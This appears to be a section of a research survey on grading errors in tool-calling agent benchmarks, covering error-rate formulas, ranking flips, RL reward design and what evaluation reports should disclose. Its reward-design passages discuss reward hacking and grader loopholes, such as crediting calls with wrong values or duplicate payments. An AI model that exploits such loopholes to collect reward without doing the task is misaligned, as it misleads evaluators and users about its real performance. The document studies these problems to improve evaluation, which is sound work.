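The last row comes from You and colleagues, who used ToolNet, an earlier planning method, as a baseline. ToolNet chose nearly all the right functions but produced a correct plan for only about 3 of the 558 tasks. You and colleagues also measured whether each plan passed the output of one call to the right later call. ToolNet's F1 on this was just 3.4%, which helps explain why so few of its plans were correct. The partial scores are useful here for finding the fault, but the 92.6% for choosing functions greatly overstates ToolNet's ability.

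Whether partial credit is fair depends on how the parts of a task are related. If a user asks for the weather in three cities and the agent gets one wrong, the other two forecasts are still useful, so a score of 67% seems about right. But if an agent looks up the wrong customer and then makes nine otherwise correct calls on that customer's account, counting correct calls could give it 90%, even though it has done nothing for the person who asked and may have harmed someone else.

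The same applies within a single call. A payment with the right currency, date and message but the wrong recipient has three of four values right, yet it is worse than no payment. Anthropic's advice to give partial credit for tasks with several components makes sense for separate pieces of work, but less so for the arguments of one call.

Liang and colleagues tried a measure that fits connected steps better. On 30 multi-turn conversations from BFCL, they counted how many were still completely correct after each turn. Neither the original Qwen3-8B nor their fine-tuned version completed a conversation without an error, so a pass rate would have shown no difference. But after two turns, the fine-tuned model still had 15 conversations without an error, compared with one for the original. Because a conversation gets no further credit after its first mistake, an agent can't make up for choosing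 the wrong customer by handling that customer's account well. The measure would be too harsh for the three weather forecasts, where an early mistake does not affect the later answers.

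## What grading errors do to scores and rankings

The graders described so far make different mistakes and take different things to build, and the table compares eight of them. The "Same verdict" column covers regrading one saved output, because a model may also answer differently each time.

| Grader | What it compares | Main source of false failures | Main source of false passes | Same verdict? | Main cost |
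|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | text | harmless differences in layout or wording | wrong references | yes | one reference per task |
| Word overlap (UniToolCall) | shared words | paraphrases | one decisive wrong word | yes | one reference per task |
| Gorilla's script | function, key arguments, domain | answers it cannot extract | any hub model from the right domain | yes | a database of valid calls |
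| BFCL, single-turn | parsed call and accepted values | correct values missing from the list | different values that normalisation merges | yes | listing the accepted values |
| Switchcraft's checker | parsed call and one reference | wrong references | similar texts with different meanings | yes | running a small model |
| BFCL, multi-turn | state and results after each turn | questions, or work done a turn early | harmful changes that the agent undoes | yes | simulating eight services |
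| τ²-bench | final database and required text | wrong references, free-text notes | doing nothing | yes, unless a judge takes part | simulating a business and its customers |
| LiveMCPBench | whole run and key points | key points stricter than the request | unsupported claims of success | no | two model calls per task |

Most of these graders consistently give the same output the same grade, so regrading doesn't correct their mistakes. A correct output graded against a wrong reference fails every time.

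### From error rates to a score

Let a be the share of a model's outputs that are correct. The grader fails a share β of the correct outputs and passes a share α of the wrong ones. The outputs that pass are therefore a(1 − β) correct ones and (1 − a)α wrong ones, and the measured score m is their sum:

```
m = a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α
  = α + a(1 − α − β)
```

The same relation appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The relation comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

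*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives both error rates for a set of 141 answers to ordinary questions. Human reviewers judged 115 of them correct, or 82%. Exact match failed 48 of those 115 and passed none of the 26 wrong answers, so α was 0, β was 42% and the score was 48%. A looser rule, which passes an answer if one text contains the other, failed 19 correct answers and passed 2 wrong ones, for a score of 70%.

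The formula also implies that a model that is always wrong scores α and a perfect model scores 1 − β. τ-bench's airline tasks may have had both a floor above zero and a ceiling below 100%. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, and Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors in the data capped scores at about 70%.

If a benchmark has a low ceiling, scores may hardly rise with model size. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before extra training, the smallest scored 66.0% on xLAM tasks and the largest 78.3%. On Glaive tasks, the same two models scored 42.0% and 44.8%, and no model exceeded 48.3% after training. Glaive is probably not that hard, because all eight models that Agarwal and colleagues tested solved 74% of its queries under their own checker. More likely, many of the reference answers are hard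 to reproduce exactly, but nobody has reviewed the failed outputs to confirm this.

### When two models change places

Suppose a grader accepts a fraction α of incorrect calls and rejects a fraction β of correct ones, and these rates are the same for two models. The gap between the models' scores is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β. If α is 5% and β is 15%, models with true success rates of 80% and 70% score 69% and 61%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better model stays ahead as long as α and β add up to less than 100%.

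A grader that makes errors at different rates for different models can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose the grader never passes a wrong output. Model A is right 80% of the time and the grader fails 10% of its correct outputs, so it scores 72%. Model B is right 75% of the time and the grader fails only 2% of its correct outputs, so it scores 73.5% and ranks first. With B's score fixed, A ranks below B whenever the grader fails more than about 8% of A's correct outputs.

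Differences of this size occur in practice. In the Tool-Veritas results from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, β was 0% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for GLM-5, 6% for MiniMax-M3 and nearly 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. According to the experts, MiniMax-M3 solved two more tasks than GLM-5, but both received the same score. Each rate is based on at most six errors, so the exact values are uncertain.

If α and β are known, rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

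```
a = (m − α) / (1 − α − β)
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for scores from LLM judges, with the error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. It works for any grader, but each model needs its own rates. If an evaluator assumed a β of 5% for both A and B, the corrected scores would be 75.8% and 77.4%, and B would still be ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this problem gets worse as 1 − α − β shrinks. With α and β both at 30%, the correction divides by 0.4, so a two-point error in the measured score becomes a five-point error in the corrected one.

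### Errors that cancel and errors that compound

False passes raise a score and false failures lower it, so the share of wrong verdicts can be much larger than the error in the score. On τ²-bench, for example, the audit's 11 disagreements affected 9.8% of verdicts but changed the score by only 4.5 points. The BFCL audit found 40 disagreements in 200 runs but doesn't list how many went each way, so the error in the score could be anywhere from zero to 20 points.

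Even when a grader's errors nearly cancel out in the score, a developer who reads the failed runs to find out what to fix will waste time on correct ones and never see the bad ones that passed. How closely the errors cancel also depends on the model's true accuracy. With α and β both at 10%, a model that is right half the time correctly scores 50%, but weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low. For example, a true 30% becomes 34%, and a true 90% becomes 82%.

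On long tasks, false failures build up. If a grader checks every call, requires all of them to pass and wrongly fails 2% of correct calls, a correct ten-call task passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and a correct twenty-call task with probability 67%. A small difference in false failure rates between models grows in the same way. Suppose model A solves 80% of ten-call tasks and model B solves 75%, but the grader wrongly fails 2% of A's correct calls and 1% of B's. A would score 65% and B 68%.

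False passes become rarer on long tasks because the grader has to pass every wrong call in the task. If the grader passes 10% of wrong calls, a ten-call task passes about 8% of the time with one wrong call and less than 1% with two. All-or-nothing grading of long tasks therefore tends to make agents look worse than they are.

These figures assume that errors on different calls are independent. In practice, a model that writes dates in a format the grader rejects may have every call marked wrong in one task and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, the same number of them affects fewer tasks, so 82% is closer to a worst case. Comparing only the final state avoids most of the problem, because the grader makes one comparison per task, however many calls the agent made.

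### Why error rates differ between models

Some models are more familiar than others with the format that a benchmark expects. In *STAR*, Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on function calls written in JSON. Its score on BFCL fell slightly, from 47.3% to 44.6%, but its score on ACEBench, which requires calls written like Python code, fell from 27.2% to 2.1%. Another version, trained on the same data by a different method, scored 53.0% on ACEBench. Fine-tuning on JSON had probably left the first model unable to follow the other format. Its failures are grading errors only if the benchmark is meant to test the choice of functions and arguments, not the format.

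Models also differ in how often they solve a task in an unusual but valid way. A strict grader is more likely to penalize a cautious agent that looks up an order twice or asks before cancelling it. Bhat and colleagues' system, which makes extra setup calls, is one example.

A model can also learn a benchmark's conventions in training. When Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model on xLAM data, its score on held-out xLAM tasks rose by 19.6 points. It rose by only 2.4 points on ToolACE, another dataset of function calls, and fell by 1.5 on Glaive. The largest model's score rose by 10.4 points on xLAM, stayed the same on ToolACE and fell by 1.4 on Glaive. Some of the xLAM gain may be real skill at that kind of task, but some could come from learning which optional arguments xLAM's references include and how they spell values, which also raises exact-match scores.

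### Call matching as a training reward

The most direct way to fit a model to a grader is to train on the grader's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A program that compares calls can supply the reward without running any functions. The studies below mostly use a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

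```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation
```

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the New York forecast. Two use "New York" and two use "NYC", but the reference has only "New York". With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are +1 for "New York" and −1 for "NYC", so training discourages a correct answer. The model's β on this grader then falls and its score rises, although it has not become better at getting forecasts.

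Under a strict reward, the model also learns nothing from a task if all four attempts fail, because every advantage is zero even when one attempt was nearly right. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives partial credit. Its reward adds points for function names, argument names and argument values, then rescales the total to run from −3 to 3. Following the output format earns another point.

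The reference call `get_weather(city="New York", days=3)` is worth four points: one for the function name, one for the argument names and two for the values. A call with `days=8` gets three points, which rescales to 1.5. As written, the formula gives the same score to a call to the wrong function, such as `get_traffic(city="New York", days=3)`.

In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap with a gated reward. A call gets 0.4 for the right function, another 0.3 if the argument names are also right, and the last 0.3 if the values are right too. The call with `days=8` gets 0.7 and the traffic call gets nothing.

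Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued for the strict approach in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. Their reward is 1 if the format, function and arguments are all correct, with the arguments in any order, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with two partial rewards. One gave 0.2 for the correct format, and the other also gave 0.2 for the correct function name.

The table shows how strict and partial rewards affected test scores. Each row uses a single base model, but scores are not comparable across rows.

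| Study | Base model | Test | Strict reward | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL v3 | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | BFCL v3 | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | BFCL v3 | 36.0% | 44.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL single-turn | 84.8% | 83.7% (format), 82.6% (format and name) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL v3 | 53.9% | 57.7% (ToolRL), 59.6% (gated) |
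| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | BFCL v3 | 51.1% | 48.6% (ToolRL), 51.7% (similarity) |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | ACEBench | 35.7% | 40.5% (ToolRL), 53.0% (similarity) |

Partial credit usually did better, but Zhang and colleagues got better results with a strict reward. They attribute this to partial credit encouraging reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect points without doing the task. Their partial rewards gave credit for the format and the function name but none for partly correct arguments, so this result is not evidence against a finer reward like ToolRL's.

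The tests also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' average leaves out irrelevance tasks, where the model should not call a function. On those tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 56.4% when trained with Qian and colleagues' partial-credit reward and 12.2% with their strict reward, the largest difference between the two rewards for that model. On the curated single-turn calls, the same two models scored 78.0% and 76.4%. The strict reward hardly affected how well the model wrote calls, but it left the model calling functions far too often. Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern, with a 22-point difference on the calls and almost none on the irrelevance tasks.

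Small differences in the table should not carry much weight. When Liu and colleagues repeated the ToolRL training on Qwen2.5-7B, they got 57.7%, which is 0.7 points below the score Qian and colleagues had reported for the same model. The similarity reward's lead over the strict one on BFCL is only 0.6 points, which is within that gap, but its 17-point lead on ACEBench is harder to dismiss.

Ni and colleagues' similarity reward compares text values by ROUGE-L, as UniToolCall does, so it can also give a high score to a longer text that contains a wrong amount. Numbers passed as separate arguments must match exactly, so the problem is limited to amounts written inside text.

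Loopholes in partial rewards can be hard to foresee. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward that matched calls by function name and argument names. A call with entirely wrong values therefore got full credit for coverage until the researchers added a term for values. The coverage term also encouraged extra calls, because each one raised the chance of a match without a penalty. Liu and colleagues' gated reward doesn't penalize extra calls either, so an agent that pays Ana twice would get full marks.

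Some researchers train models on a benchmark's own tasks or checks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses BFCL questions and gives a reward of 1 for a normalised exact match. *RC-GRPO* (2026) calculates the reward by multiplying the score from a check of the final state by the score from a check that the agent made the reference calls. Both are reasonable ways to study training, but a BFCL score from a model trained this way can't be compared with that of a model trained without the grader.

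Laskar and colleagues used one scoring function for both the reward and the test, and present this consistency as an advantage. It also means that the test cannot reveal a flaw in the reward. If the function accepts a certain kind of wrong call, training can encourage that call and the test will count it as a success. In their results, however, ordinary fine-tuning on reference calls, rather than GRPO, scored highest in 15 of 18 comparisons where the training and test data came from the same source. So far, imitating the references seems to fit a model to a benchmark at least as well as optimising the grader's score.

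### Consequences for safety

Developers and governments evaluate whether models can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack. A false failure makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model completes half of a set of ten-call attack tasks. A model that completes 60% of them would score 49% if the grader wrongly failed 2% of its correct calls, so the developer would not add the safeguards.

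A complete parsing failure, like the one Wang and Sang found, is worse because no formula can recover the true rate from the score. When β is 100% and α is 0, the score is zero whatever the model can do. If a model scores zero on a dangerous task, someone should read the raw outputs before concluding that it lacks the ability.

Grading errors can make models look much less capable than they are, as they did on physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and separated the models' errors from errors in the grading and in the problems. Rule-based graders had rejected correct answers written in an equivalent mathematical form. The review showed that the leading benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models had little room to improve on them.

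False passes make an agent's measured failure rate too low, which matters when deciding whether the agent is reliable enough to use. If a grader passes half of all wrong refunds and never fails a correct one, an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong appears to get 5% wrong. A company handling 10,000 refunds a month would expect 500 mistakes and get 1,000. In the *Veritas* audit, the grader caught only 53% of slightly altered solutions on 33 τ²-bench tasks, which suggests that the example is realistic.

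Reviewers should therefore choose which outputs to read first based on the purpose of the test. In a test for dangerous capabilities, they should start with the outputs marked as failures, because any successes the grader missed will be among them. In a reliability test, they should start with the passes.

These errors can also reach regulators. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) point out that the EU AI Act, a voluntary US framework and a Chinese national standard all call for documented evidence from evaluations, though none requires a particular academic benchmark. They also looked for hidden errors in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. For one model and benchmark, their software could extract an answer from only 44% of the outputs and counted the rest as wrong. Another bug, introduced while they were fixing an earlier one, made some measured differences exactly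 zero. They noticed it only when they inspected the raw scores, because it wasn't visible in the final numbers.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

Six pieces of information would let readers judge most of the problems above.

| Disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Grader version | BFCL's developers have corrected accepted answers since release, so a verdict can change between versions |
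| Native or prompt mode | GPT-4 scored 79.65% in one and 85.65% in the other |
| Parser and chat template | a mismatch can turn 96% into 0% |
| Audited sample | readers need to know how many passes and failures people checked, and how they chose them |
| Both error rates, for each model | a single disagreement rate does not show whether the score is too high or too low |
| Repeated runs | one agent scored anywhere from 57.9% to 76.8% on LiveMCPBench |

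Reviewers sample from passes and failures, but α and β are shares of wrong and correct outputs, so estimating them requires scaling up the sample counts. Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs pass, and reviewers read 100 passes and 100 failures at random. They find 4 wrong outputs among the passes and 20 correct ones among the failures, which implies 28 false passes and 60 false failures across all 1,000 outputs. The model was right on 700 − 28 + 60 = 732 outputs, so its true success rate is about 73.2%, β is 60/732 or 8.2%, and α is 28/268 or 10.4%. Because the sample is small, the number of false failures could plausibly be between 39 and 87, which moves the corrected score by two or three points either way.

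Reading 200 outputs for each model would take about 36 hours at the audit's pace of 11 minutes per run. A team could spend that time on a major release but not on every experiment. A team that cannot review every model could at least avoid ranking models whose scores are a few points apart.

Repeated runs are useful even with a fixed grader, because the model's outputs vary. Over 20 runs on an earlier set of models, Agarwal and colleagues found that 10% to 22% of outcomes changed at least once, depending on the model. *ProCredit* (2026) reports BFCL scores over three training runs with their spread. For the larger of its two models, the multi-turn scores were 53.8% ± 1.9 with the new method and 52.2% ± 1.6 with standard GRPO, and the researchers declined to rank the methods. They also state that they never used BFCL to train models or to choose which version to report.

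Some papers already disclose most of the set-up. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) gives the exact version of the BFCL code, the test categories, the sampling settings and the number of attempts per task. Liu and Han go further by releasing their test pairs, the ruling on each pair and the reason for it, and a script that recomputes their main table without calling a model. If a model's saved outputs are missing, the script reports the model as skipped and never counts it as a pass.
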